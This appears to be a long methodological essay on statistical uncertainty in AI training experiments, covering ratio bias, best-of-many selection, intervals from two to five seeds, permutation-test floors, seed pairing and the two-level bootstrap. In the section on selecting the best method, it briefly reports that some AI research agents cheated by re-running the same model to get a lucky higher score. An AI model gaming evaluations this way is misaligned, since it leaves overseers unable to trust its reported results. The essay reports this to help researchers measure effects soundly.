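For a variable with a persistence of 0.95, the true response after ten periods is 0.60. By this formula, the estimates would average about 0.27 with 50 periods of data, 0.42 with 100 and 0.50 with 200, even if the analyst observed the shocks perfectly. In Herbst and Johannsen's simulations, controlling for the variable's previous value removed much of the bias at short horizons but little of it after ten periods. Their proposed correction removes part of the rest.

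Montiel Olea and colleagues' 2024 theory covers a different bias, which comes from using a slightly wrong model, and leaves out the small-sample bias that Herbst and Johannsen described. Suppose a variable has a persistence of 0.85 and also responds to the previous period's shock with a coefficient of 0.1. Its true response after two periods is 0.81. An autoregression with one lag squares its one-period estimate, which underestimates the true response by about 0.04, however long the series is. A local projection avoids this error by estimating the two-period response directly.

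In general, they prove that the bias of a VAR can be as large as

$$\frac{|\text{bias}|}{SE_{\text{VAR}}} = \sqrt{T \times m}\;\sqrt{\frac{SE_{\text{LP}}^2}{SE_{\text{VAR}}^2}-1}$$

where SE stands for standard error, LP for local projection, and m is the share of the variance in the VAR's errors that comes from effects the model omits. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Local Projections or VARs?*, work through a case with 100 periods, an m of just 1%, and a VAR standard error 0.4 times that of the local projection. The bias can then be 2.29 standard errors, and a 90% interval would have coverage below 30%. A standard test at the 5% level would detect an error of this kind only about 17% of the time. The VAR is safe only if its standard error is as large as the local projection's, which one can achieve by including many more lags.

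These are worst cases, so the 2025 paper also reports simulations of 400 artificial economies modelled on 207 American data series. The simulations include both kinds of bias, and the estimates have the usual small-sample corrections. When a standard criterion chose the number of lags, nominal 90% VAR intervals covered the true effect less than 80% of the time in most of the economies at every horizon beyond two quarters. Local projection intervals did much better, especially with a studentised bootstrap.

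The drawback of a local projection is its wider interval. In four published applications, the VAR's standard error at horizons beyond a year was typically about 0.4 times that of the local projection, so switching to a local projection would make the interval about 2.5 times as wide. The VAR's estimates also usually had lower average squared error in the simulations. An economist might reasonably take the point estimate from a VAR and the interval from a local projection. An economist could also widen the VAR's interval to allow for the worst bias, but the result is usually about as wide as the local projection's or wider.

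### Which measures of training effects have this problem?

A plain difference in average rates, the most common measure in alignment research, has no small-sample bias. The average rate over a random sample of runs and prompts is correct on average, however small the sample, and so is the difference between two such averages. With three runs per recipe, the interval may well be too narrow, but the small sample does not systematically shift its centre.

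Bias appears when researchers use the averages in a calculation other than a simple sum or difference. An example is the average absolute change in behaviour across several tests, which ignores the direction of each change. If training changed nothing, the true value is zero but every estimate is positive, so a percentile interval will almost never contain zero.

Ratios are another example. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported on AI agents that devise and test training methods to reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy in small open models. They measured success as the share of the safety gap that a method closes:

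$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A perfect score is 1, so the denominator is the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. If each score is the share of answers that are good, the fraction of that gap remaining after training is the trained model's failure rate divided by the original model's.

Suppose the original model's true failure rate is 0.10, with a standard error of 0.03, as it would be with 100 yes-or-no questions. If the measured rate comes out one standard error too low, at 0.07, the remaining-gap ratio is 43% too high. If it comes out one standard error too high, at 0.13, the ratio is only 23% too low. The errors don't cancel, and the ratio is too high on average by about

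$$\left(\frac{0.03}{0.10}\right)^2 = 9\%$$

If training really halves the failure rate, the estimated remaining gap would average about 0.545 instead of 0.5, which is 9% too high, and the method would seem to close 45.5% of the gap instead of 50%. The 9% is an approximation, and the exact figure for 100 yes-or-no questions is between 11% and 12%.

The bias in Chen and colleagues' results is probably smaller. They accepted benchmarks on which the original model scored up to 0.9, so the denominator could be as small as 0.10, but they chose models with a lot of room to improve. Their benchmarks averaged around 200 examples, which would give a bias of 4.5% even with a denominator of 0.10. The minimum was 25 examples, and with so few, a model with a 10% failure rate would show no failures 7% of the time, making the ratio undefined.

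Testing both models on the same questions also reduces the bias. If the trained model fails only on questions that the original model also failed, the sampling errors in the two failure rates move together and the ratio of the rates has no bias.

### Intervals for a ratio

No one seems to have compared interval methods for this measure, but a simple case is easy to calculate exactly. Suppose again that the original model has a true failure rate of 10% and that we test it on 100 questions. Suppose we also know that the trained model's rate is exactly 5%, so the true remaining gap is 0.5 and all the uncertainty is in the denominator. Working through every possible number of failures gives these coverage rates:

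| Method | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Ratio ± 1.96 standard errors | 93% |
| The same, after subtracting the estimated bias | 93% |
| Log scale | 95% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 97% |
| Hall's interval | 88% |
| Studentised bootstrap | 84% |

The log-scale method takes the logarithm of the ratio, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors of that logarithm, and converts the endpoints back to ratios. If the original model fails 10 of the 100 questions, the log-scale interval runs from 0.28 to 0.90, compared with 0.21 to 0.79 for the plain interval. The log-scale interval extends further above the estimate than below it, which is appropriate because the estimated ratio can be much too low with no sign of this in the data.

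Correcting the bias doesn't help here. The bias comes from samples in which the original model happens to fail rarely, so the ratio is much too high. But those samples also have large standard errors, so their intervals usually contain the true value. The plain interval misses the true value when the original model fails 15 times or more, because the ratio is then too low, and the correction lowers it further.

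The percentile bootstrap works well for the ratio, although it failed for persistence. The measured failure rate is unbiased, and the percentile interval for the ratio is the interval for the rate with its ends converted. The estimate of persistence was already biased before it was converted into a response. The studentised interval does badly for the ratio because a ratio's standard error is very sensitive to the denominator. It worked for local projections, which are ordinary regression coefficients.

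The log scale therefore seems a sensible default for ratios with a small denominator, though it is undefined when the trained model has no failures. With a denominator of 0.5 and 200 questions, the bias is only 0.5%, so the choice of scale hardly matters. Reporting the plain difference in failure rates next to the ratio avoids the problem.

### The best of many methods

Selecting the best-scoring method can cause a larger bias. Chen and colleagues' agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem, and the headline result is the score of the best one. This score is biased upwards, as the researchers acknowledge, because the best-scoring method was probably lucky as well as good.

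Suppose all 150 methods truly closed 20% of the gap, and each measurement had an independent error with a standard error of three points. The highest of 150 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would appear to close about 28%. Resampling the questions and picking the best method again in each resample would add more random error to the scores. The winning scores would then average about 31%, and nearly all of them would be above 25%. A percentile interval would therefore miss the true 20% almost every time.

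The agents' methods differed in quality, and later ones built on earlier ones, so the actual bias is probably smaller than this. It still affects the comparison with human researchers, because their 30 ideas covered seven of the problems, or about four ideas per problem, and the top score among four equally good ideas is on average only about one standard deviation too high. Some agents deliberately exploited the noise. Of the 39 attempts that Chen and colleagues confirmed as cheating, 26 re-ran the same model hoping for a higher score, and one of these reached the top three for its problem.

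Bootstrapping only the winner's score doesn't remove the bias, because the lucky score is still at the centre of the interval. Researchers can avoid it by retesting the winner on data that wasn't used to choose it. Chen and colleagues did this with a benchmark they never showed to the agents, and the top-ranked method beat the original model on it for all ten problems. They then used the same benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to put through behavioural audits, so after that only the audits gave an unbiased test.

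## What can two to five training runs show?

A run-level interval reduces each training run to one number, so most alignment studies have two to five numbers per recipe. The common interval methods behave very differently with so few numbers, even for a simple difference in average rates. All the intervals below apply to the recipes only on the prompts used, since allowing for new prompts requires a further step.

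### Why the percentile interval is too narrow

With three runs, the 95% percentile bootstrap interval for a recipe's average is the range from the lowest run to the highest. The bootstrap draws three runs with replacement, so the probability that it draws the lowest run all three times is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27, or 3.7%. Since this is more than 2.5%, the 2.5th percentile of the resampled averages is the lowest run. By the same argument, the upper end is the highest run.

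The range of three run scores misses the true average whenever all three fall on the same side of it. If run scores are symmetric around their average, this happens with probability 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, so the "95%" interval, which is this range, has 75% coverage. With two runs, the interval is again the range, and its coverage is 50%.

Comparing two recipes with two runs each is only slightly better. The interval then extends from the smallest to the largest difference between a run of one recipe and a run of the other. Knopov and Shvai point out that when the recipes are equally good and variation between runs dominates, this interval contains zero only if the two pairs of scores overlap. The pairs overlap in four of the six ways to assign two of the four scores to the first recipe, so coverage is 4/6, or 67%.

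The low coverage has two causes. The first, which Hesterberg gives, is that the bootstrap understates the variance, by a third with three runs. The second, more important cause is that a few runs often happen to have similar scores, which makes the estimated spread too small, and the percentile interval does not correct for this.

The t-interval corrects both. It extends t × s/√n on either side of the mean, where n is the number of runs and s is the sample SD, calculated by dividing by n − 1. The multiplier t depends on n. The table gives the coverage of three intervals when run scores follow a bell curve.

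| Runs | Multiplier in the t-interval | Coverage of t-interval | Coverage with 1.96 instead | Coverage of percentile interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 95% | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 4.30 | 95% | 81% | 75% |
| 4 | 3.18 | 95% | 86% | 80% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 95% | 88% | about 84% |

Both of the methods that give undercovering intervals are still in use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends reporting several seeds and offers two intervals, one based on the bell curve and one from a percentile bootstrap. *RUBRIC* (2026) uses percentile intervals over five or ten seeds, but warns that coverage may differ from 95% because five runs allow only 126 distinct resamples.

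For the four insecure-code differences, the percentile interval is 1.25 to 5.25 percentage points. The t-interval is −0.7 to 7.3, which is twice as wide and includes zero. Its lower end isn't believable, because the secure-code models gave almost no bad answers, so training on insecure code could hardly have reduced that rate. This suggests that the t-interval's bell-curve assumption fits these runs badly.

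### Welch's interval for two recipes

When two recipes have separate runs, their spreads may differ too. *Welch's interval* allows for this. It extends t × SE either side of the difference in means, where

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A}+\frac{s_B^2}{n_B}}, \qquad \nu = \frac{SE^4}{\dfrac{(s_A^2/n_A)^2}{n_A-1}+\dfrac{(s_B^2/n_B)^2}{n_B-1}}$$

and ν, the *degrees of freedom*, determines the multiplier. With n runs per recipe, ν lies between n − 1 and 2(n − 1). It is highest when the two spreads are equal.

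*SWE-Trail* (2026) tested a way to improve training data for coding agents by using records of past attempts at a software problem to decide where a new attempt should try alternatives. It trained a 124-billion-parameter model three times on the resulting data and three times on ordinary independent attempts. On a test of 300 problems, the first three models solved 203, 196 and 192, and the other three solved 189, 191 and 190.

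The difference in means is 7 problems, or 2.33 percentage points. The sample SDs are 5.57 and 1.00 problems, so

- SE = √(5.57²/3 + 1.00²/3) = 3.27 problems, or 1.09 points
- ν = 2.13, which gives a multiplier of 4.06
- the 95% interval is 2.33 ± 4.42, or −2.1 to 6.8 points.

A percentile bootstrap that resamples the runs within each group gives an interval of 0.8 to 4.2 points. From that interval alone, a reader would conclude that the new data helped, but Welch's interval does not show whether it did.

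Bootstrap and Welch intervals can differ even more in a smaller study. Knopov and Shvai compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs each, on a score between 0 and 1. Their 95% bootstrap interval for the difference, which resampled test images as well as runs, was −0.005 to 0.016. The Welch interval was wider, at −0.032 to 0.043, even though it was only a 90% interval.

Three runs can be enough to show an effect that is large compared with the spread between runs. In *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, Javat and Kazakov (2026) modified language models that send each piece of text to a few of many specialised subnetworks. They gave the part that chooses the subnetworks a running memory and computed t-intervals from three seeds. In one family of models, a memory that accumulated across layers predicted later choices 19.4 points more accurately than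 one that kept only the latest entry, with an interval from 13.2 to 25.6. They also wanted to show that the memory lowered scores on ordinary tests by less than one point. In the other family, the estimated change was −0.16 points, but the interval ran from −1.66 to 1.35, so they called that result inconclusive.

A t-interval can also leave out the variation between training runs on one side of a comparison. *RealGuard* (2026) reports t-intervals for models that screen prompts and answers for harmful content. The smallest model, trained three times, beat a published competitor by 1.21 points, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.62. The calculation treats the competitor's score as fixed, so it compares a recipe with one particular model. If the competitor's recipe varies as much between runs as RealGuard's, the standard error for a comparison of recipes doubles and the interval becomes 0.4 to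 2.0, which would still show a clear improvement.

Three runs give such a poor estimate of the spread that two studies with the same design could report t-intervals whose widths differ by a factor of 12. The 95% coverage is an average over all such studies, and the unusually narrow intervals contain the true value less than 95% of the time.

### How low can a permutation test go?

The permutation test that Jose and Stastny used doesn't assume a bell curve, but with few runs there are few ways to relabel them, which limits how small the p-value can be. With three runs per recipe, there are 20 ways to choose which three scores belong to the first recipe. Even if every run of one recipe beats every run of the other, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, because swapping the two recipes' labels gives an equally extreme result.

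The table also shows how far apart two recipes' averages must be before a t-interval excludes zero, assuming both samples have the same SD. The last column is for matched pairs of runs, where the test flips the sign of each pair's difference instead of relabelling the runs.

| Runs per recipe | Difference at which the t-interval excludes zero | Lowest two-sided p-value, separate runs | Lowest two-sided p-value, matched pairs |
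|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 SDs | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.3 SDs | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.7 SDs | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 1.5 SDs | 0.008 | 0.063 |

A study with three runs per recipe therefore can't reach p < 0.05 in a two-sided test, however large the effect. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) used a similar test based on ranks, with three seeds per group, and got exactly p = 0.10 on every measure. Its appendix notes that this value means the groups were completely separated and is "not a null result". *SWE-Trail* reports p = 0.05 because it used a one-sided test, which counts only relabellings that favour the new method. A one-sided test is reasonable if the researchers committed to the direction in advance, but most studies of side effects should test for changes in either direction.

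The floor also limits how many effects a study can test. With five runs per recipe, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0079. A Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so if a study tests seven effects, the threshold falls to 0.0071 and none of them can be significant.

Once the two groups of results don't overlap, the p-value doesn't depend on how far apart they are. *SWE-Trail* repeated the comparison with a 14-billion-parameter model. The runs trained on the new data solved 43, 44 and 43 problems, and those trained on the ordinary data solved 35, 33 and 34. The p-value is the same as for the larger model, although the gap is now much bigger than the spread within either group. Welch's interval, from 2.4 to 3.8 points, does reflect the gap and the spread. It can do this because it assumes that results follow a bell curve, and three runs per group are too few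 to check that assumption.

A permutation test also gives an interval, which contains every difference the test would not reject. Suppose the two recipes' scores have the same distribution apart from a shift. With three runs each, the range from the smallest to the largest difference between a run of one recipe and a run of the other is then an exact 90% interval. For the 124-billion-parameter model, this interval is 0.3 to 4.7 points. With two runs each, the same range is an exact 67% interval, although it is also the percentile bootstrap's nominal 95% interval.

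### Do more sophisticated bootstraps help?

Statisticians have several improved bootstraps, but none of them works well with so few runs.

The *BCa interval* (bias-corrected and accelerated) uses the same resampled averages as the percentile interval but takes different percentiles to correct for bias and skew. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), it did better than the percentile interval for the share of test items a model gets right. It became reliable with more than 50 items if that share was below 90%.

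With a handful of runs, BCa can't do much, because no resampled average can lie outside the range of the observed runs. That range misses the centre of a symmetric distribution whenever all n runs fall on the same side, which limits coverage to

$$1 - 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

The range from the lowest to the highest result contains the true median 75% of the time with three runs, 87.5% with four and 94% with five. An interval inside that range can't contain the median more often, so no choice of percentiles can give 95% coverage with five runs or fewer.

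The studentised interval, also called the *bootstrap-t*, can extend beyond the observed runs. With three runs, one resample in nine consists of the same run drawn three times. Its standard error is zero, so dividing by it gives an infinite ratio, which makes the 95% interval infinite. With four runs, the interval is finite but can be implausibly wide. For the insecure-code differences, it extends from about −15 to 6.4 percentage points, because resamples that contain only the similar runs, 5.00 and 5.50, have very small standard errors and therefore very large ratios.

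Bayesian intervals depend on what the analyst assumes beforehand. The *Bayesian bootstrap* gives the observed runs random weights, so its interval also stays inside their range. If the analyst assumes that results follow a bell curve, with no prior knowledge of its centre or spread, the interval is exactly the t-interval.

A Bayesian analysis helps most when the analyst knows something about the spread from other runs. The simplest way to use that knowledge is to pool the spread across recipes, which doesn't require a Bayesian calculation. *SWE-Trail* lists three scores for each of ten training sets. If the run SD is the same for all ten, pooling the 30 runs gives an estimate of 3.3 problems, with 20 degrees of freedom instead of about two. The multiplier falls from 4.06 to 2.09, and the interval for the new data becomes 0.5 to 4.2 points, which excludes zero.

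The ten sample SDs range from 1.0 to 5.6 problems, but each comes from only three runs, so that much variation is unsurprising even if the true SDs are all equal. Pooling them is therefore defensible. It would have been riskier in Han's study, where changing the training data probably also changed the SD.

### Skewed and two-peaked runs

The t-interval's 95% coverage depends on run scores following a bell curve. If the scores are skewed or fall into two groups, a small sample may miss the long tail or one of the groups.

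In an example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), about 5% of runs of a standard learning algorithm did very badly on a simple navigation task. A sample of ten runs includes none of these about 60% of the time, and researchers then overestimate the average performance and underestimate the spread. For this reason, both the t-interval and the percentile interval missed the true average in the example. About 20 runs were enough for an accurate bootstrap interval. The paper's recommendation to use the bootstrap by default makes sense only because it is meant for experiments with tens of runs. According to the paper, five runs are almost never enough for strong claims.

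Two-peaked scores can occur in alignment research too. In the insecure-code study, three of the four runs became misaligned. Suppose for simplicity that each run has a 75% chance of becoming misaligned, that all misaligned runs have nearly the same rate of bad answers, and that the rest have a rate near zero. All four runs would then turn out alike in 32% of four-run studies. Any interval calculated from those scores alone would be extremely narrow and would miss the recipe's average, so even the t-interval's coverage could not exceed 68%. A Bayesian analysis with prior information about the spread would at least keep the interval wide.

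Skew does less harm to a comparison if both recipes have it, because the long tails partly cancel in the difference. Knopov and Shvai checked this with 1,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their seed and whose scores had a long tail of poor results. They drew two groups at random, shifted one group's scores by a known amount, and used a Welch-based test of whether the groups were practically equivalent. When the shift was just large enough that the groups no longer counted as equivalent, the test should have declared equivalence at most 5% of the time, and the highest rate was 5.5%. This is weaker evidence for groups of two or three runs, because the test hardly ever declared equivalence at those sizes.

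The skew may not cancel when the intervention itself creates it. The secure-code controls all had rates near zero, so they could not offset the skew in the insecure-code results.

### What simulations of few seeds found

Reinforcement learning researchers ran into these problems several years before alignment researchers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, the groups looked significantly different. A single split is weak evidence, because one can always split ten runs into the best five and the worst five.

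In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) measured how often such false differences occur. They took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups at random, and tested for a difference between them. With five runs per group, a percentile bootstrap found a difference about 10% of the time and Welch's test slightly more than 5% of the time. The paper's opening example compares two sets of runs of the same algorithm, yet the 95% bootstrap interval for the difference excludes zero and Welch's test gives a p-value of 0.031.

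The bootstrap's extra rejections are sometimes correct. In another comparison with five runs each, the bootstrap interval excluded zero but Welch's test gave p = 0.10. When Colas and colleagues increased the number of runs to ten, both methods found a difference. This doesn't make the bootstrap's error rate acceptable, because researchers with only five runs can't tell its correct rejections from its false ones.

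*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared statistical tests on simulated scores with bell-curve, skewed and two-peaked distributions. Welch's test was among the most robust, although its false positive rate rose to about 10% when at least one algorithm's scores were skewed. The paper advises against using the bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs.

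They also advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs, but this warning is probably too broad. Their permutation test found significant differences with two or three runs per group, which an exact two-sided test at the 5% level can't do. They therefore seem to have programmed the test incorrectly.

Using a valid interval means missing more real effects. When two algorithms differed by two run SDs, Welch's test detected the difference in 37% of the simulations with three runs per group and 77% with five. Detecting smaller effects takes far more runs. For instance, *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts the requirement at 16 runs per recipe for a five-point gain when the run SD is five points.

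### Sharing seeds between recipes

Many researchers train both recipes with the same list of seeds and then analyse the differences within each pair. This can narrow the interval, because luck that affects both runs in a pair cancels. With n pairs, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two runs in a pair. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) highly recommends pairing for this reason, though it adds that pairing may not make sense for every source of variation. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), a study of economic simulations, states the condition clearly. Pairing reduces the variance only if outcomes under the same seed are positively correlated.

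Reusing a seed number doesn't guarantee such a correlation. A seed only sets the starting point of a random number generator. If one recipe uses an extra random number, for example to initialise an additional weight, every later draw from that generator can differ. If the recipes use different training data, showing the examples in the same order may do little to correlate their results. Behbahani, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection*, used the same four seeds for each training set, but acknowledge that the runs still followed different paths because the images differed. The seed may also not control all the randomness. In *ERRAND* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, the seed fixes the simulated world but not the model's sampled answers.

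Sharing a seed had no apparent effect on how similarly Knopov and Shvai's image models scored images. The correlation between two models' scores for individual images was 0.878 with a shared seed and 0.876 without one.

The correlation can even be negative. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on text designed either to strengthen or to weaken a grammatical preference, using the same five seeds for both kinds of text.

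| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened | +0.76 | +0.68 | +0.84 | +0.71 | +0.66 |
| Weakened | −0.47 | −0.39 | −0.49 | −0.42 | −0.38 |

The seeds that raised the preference most with the first dataset also lowered it most with the second, and the correlation between the rows is −0.97. Perhaps some seeds made the model respond more strongly to fine-tuning of either kind. The standard error of the difference is 0.053 when calculated from the pairs, but 0.039 if we treat the ten runs as unrelated. Ignoring the shared seeds would make the interval too narrow, although the difference of 1.16 is so large that the conclusion wouldn't change.

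Pairing also has a drawback, because an analysis of n pairs has only n − 1 degrees of freedom, compared with up to 2(n − 1) for separate runs. With three pairs, the multiplier rises from 2.78 to 4.30, so pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation is above roughly 0.6. With five pairs, the threshold is about 0.3. Pairing limits the permutation test more, since the test can't reach p < 0.05 with five matched pairs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses the matched-pairs test for its comparisons, but some of these have 32 seeds.

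Researchers can't reliably choose between Welch's interval and the paired t-interval by looking at the correlation between paired runs, because with five pairs it must exceed 0.88 in size to be statistically significant. It is better to choose when designing the study. If the recipes use different seeds and share nothing else that is random, Welch's interval is appropriate. If they share seeds, the paired t-interval allows for the correlation, whether it is positive or negative. Pairing is most likely to help when the two runs in each pair share something substantial that other pairs don't use, such as a starting model or a newly generated dataset.

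## How should runs and prompts be resampled together?

Most claims about a training intervention are meant to apply to new runs and new prompts, so their confidence intervals must account for variation in both. The right way to resample depends on which prompts each run was tested on.

### Nested and crossed designs

In a *nested design*, each lower-level unit belongs to only one upper-level unit. If a researcher draws 50 fresh prompts for every run, the prompts are nested in the runs. Knopov and Shvai prove that the spread between run scores then includes chance variation from both the prompts and training. A Welch interval over runs is therefore suitable for the difference between recipes on new prompts, without further adjustment. However, four runs of each of two recipes would need 400 prompts, and differences in difficulty between prompts would no longer cancel in the comparison.

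Most alignment studies have a crossed design instead, so their results form a table with a row for each run and a column for each prompt. Scores that share a row or column tend to have correlated errors because they come from the same model or the same prompt.

Stages of training can also be nested, with several later runs starting from the same earlier model. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each of their 25 pretrained BERT models five times per task. They advise averaging over the fine-tuning seeds and resampling only the pretraining seeds. When Knopov and Shvai analysed 125 of these fine-tuned models, the pretraining seed accounted for about 38% of the variance between models on two of three language tasks. On those two tasks, treating the 125 models as independent would understate the standard error by a factor of about 1.6. Jose and Stastny's four reinforcement learning runs also all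 start from the same document-trained model.

### The two-level bootstrap

In a crossed design, the analyst can draw rows and columns separately. Knopov and Shvai describe this version for comparing two recipes:

1. Within each recipe, draw runs with replacement, as many as the recipe has.
2. Draw one set of prompts with replacement, as many as the study has. Use this same set for every drawn run of both recipes.
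3. Average each recipe's scores over its drawn runs and the drawn prompts, counting repeats, and take the difference.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take percentiles of the differences.

All of a run's answers to a prompt stay together. If run 2 is drawn twice and prompt 5 three times, run 2's answers to prompt 5 count six times. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) illustrates the same multiplication with people who respond to a list of words. In step 2, both recipes have to share the same draw of prompts because they were tested on the same prompts. Drawing a separate set for each recipe would usually make the interval too wide.

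Sellam and colleagues introduced this method to language model researchers as the *Multi-Bootstrap*. It also covers two designs that the steps above leave out. When both recipes start from the same pretrained models, the analyst resamples the paired runs together. When the comparison is with a single published model, the analyst resamples only the new recipe's runs, and the conclusion applies only to that published model. Sellam and colleagues prove that the method works in the limit as the numbers of runs and test examples grow together.

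The method for unpaired runs assumes that chance variation in the two recipes' results is uncorrelated, and a negative correlation is considered unlikely. But in the GPT-2 experiment on grammatical preferences, runs that shared a seed had a correlation of −0.97, so an analyst whose recipes share seeds should resample the runs in pairs matched by seed.

Their own case study shows how much joint resampling can matter. They tried to reduce gender bias in models that work out whom a pronoun refers to, by swapping gendered pronouns in the training text. One recipe used the altered text throughout pretraining and the other only for some extra steps at the end, with 25 runs of each. They measured bias as the correlation between a model's bias scores for 60 occupations and the real share of women in each. Using the altered text throughout lowered this correlation from 0.256 to 0.192. The one-sided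 p-value depended on what they resampled:

| What the bootstrap redraws | p-value |
|---|---|
| Runs | 0.005 |
| Occupations | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

With 25 runs per recipe, random variation between training runs was a fairly small source of error, and most of the uncertainty came from having only 60 occupations.

In another study, resampling the runs as well as the households turned a positive result into a null one. Mahmood, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Longer Records, Broader Invariance*, trained models on data from home sensors to test whether longer records change how much a model retains about a household's current behaviour. In one comparison, the estimated effect was +0.0037 on their information measure. When they averaged over five seeds and resampled only households, the interval ran from 0.0004 to 0.0075. When they also resampled the seeds, it ran from −0.0031 to 0.0128, and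 they reported a null result. Resampling only households usually narrowed their intervals by about a fifth, but here by more than half.

At least one alignment study has resampled runs and prompts together. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can learn to solve hard problems from easy examples, which would help if people can't label the hard ones reliably. With each of five seeds, the model learned from a different set of examples and was tested on the rest. The table of results therefore had gaps where a question had been used as an example, and the bootstrap skipped them. With ten high-school science questions as examples, Llama-2-70b improved on college questions 97% as much as it did with college-level examples. The 95% interval extended 59 percentage points either side, so the data were also compatible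 with a much lower figure.

### Why some of the noise counts three times

The two-level bootstrap has a flaw that can make its intervals too wide. For one recipe, we can write the score of run r on prompt p as

$$y_{rp} = \mu + a_r + b_p + e_{rp}$$

where a_r is how far the run's overall level is from the recipe's average and b_p does the same for the prompt. The *residual* e_rp is everything else, namely the run's quirks on that prompt and the noise from sampling answers. With R runs and P prompts, the true variance of the average score is

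$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{RP}$$

Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, showed that resampling rows and columns counts the last term about three times.

The reason lies in how often each score appears in a resample. In an ordinary bootstrap, the number of times an observation comes up has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 1, so its average square is about 2. In the two-level bootstrap, a score's count is the number of times its run came up multiplied by the number of times its prompt came up. The average square of this product is about 2 × 2 = 4, and its variance is about 4 − 1 = 3. With R runs and P prompts, the exact factor is

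$$\left(2-\frac{1}{R}\right)\left(2-\frac{1}{P}\right)-1$$

which is about 2 for two runs and many prompts, and 2.6 for five runs. Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, extended the result to more factors. An analyst who also resampled judges would count the noise specific to one run, prompt and judge about seven times.

As Owen explains, McCullagh proved in 2000 that no resampling method from a very broad class gives an unbiased variance for crossed data, even when the table is complete. One could correct the estimate by subtracting twice the variance found by bootstrapping single scores, but the result is sometimes negative. Owen thinks it may be better to accept an interval that is slightly too wide. Underestimates can be far larger errors. In a Netflix dataset with 100 million film ratings, resampling single ratings understates the variance that comes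 from differences between films by a factor of about 56,200.

Overcounting the residual matters little when it is a small part of the total variance. In the earlier invented study with four runs per recipe and 50 prompts, the correct standard error is 0.0472, including the variation specific to each run on particular prompts. The two-level bootstrap counts the run variance at three-quarters of its value, because there are four runs, and the residual at about two and a half times its value. These errors almost cancel, so the bootstrap's expected variance gives a standard error of 0.0465.

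In the gender bias study, overcounting may explain part of the p-value's rise from 0.053 to 0.132. But a correct joint analysis would include all the uncertainty in the analysis of occupations alone, so its p-value would probably still be at least 0.053.

*Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that resampling rows and columns is valid as the numbers of both grow. However, Menzel's *Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions* (2017) proves that no method can estimate the distribution of a crossed average with uniform accuracy across all cases. The difficulty arises when scores are dependent but uncorrelated. For example, a seed might raise the rate of bad answers on half of the prompts and lower it equally on the other half, leaving the run's average unchanged. The average over all runs and prompts then need not follow a bell curve. Hounyo and Lin's *Bootstrap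 Inference under General Two-way Clustering* (2026) distinguishes five cases and proposes a bootstrap that first determines which one applies and is valid in four of them. Most training studies probably don't need this bootstrap, because average scores usually differ between runs and between prompts.

### How often does the two-level interval contain the true effect?

Knopov and Shvai measured coverage by simulating studies of two equally good recipes. The model from each run scored the same 2,000 ordinary and 2,000 unusual items, and its result was the probability that it scored a random unusual item above a random ordinary one. They varied the number of runs per recipe from 2 to 12, the run SD from 0.002 to 0.01, and the correlation between two runs' scores for the same item, which was normally 0.8. They ran 1,000 simulated studies for each of the 31 settings and resampled each study 400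 times.

When Knopov and Shvai resampled only the items and the run SD was 0.01, the 95% intervals had coverage of about 53%, however many runs they averaged. That means the intervals were about 2.7 times too narrow. The two-level bootstrap did much better:

| Run SD | Correlation between runs | Runs per recipe | Coverage of 95% two-level interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.5 | 2 | 91% |
| 0.010 | 0.8 | 2 | 83.5% |
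| 0.010 | 0.95 | 2 | 72.5% |
| 0.010 | 0.95 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.010 | 0.8 | 5 to 8 | 94–95% |
| 0.005 | 0.8 | 2 to 12 | 96–99% |
| 0.002 | 0.8 | 2 to 12 | 98–100% |

Coverage is too low with two runs because the bootstrap understates the spread between them. The bootstrap also overcounts residual noise, which can compensate for the understated spread. A high correlation makes coverage worse because the models nearly agree on each item, leaving too little residual noise to compensate. In the last row, residual noise dominates, so overcounting it makes the intervals too wide.

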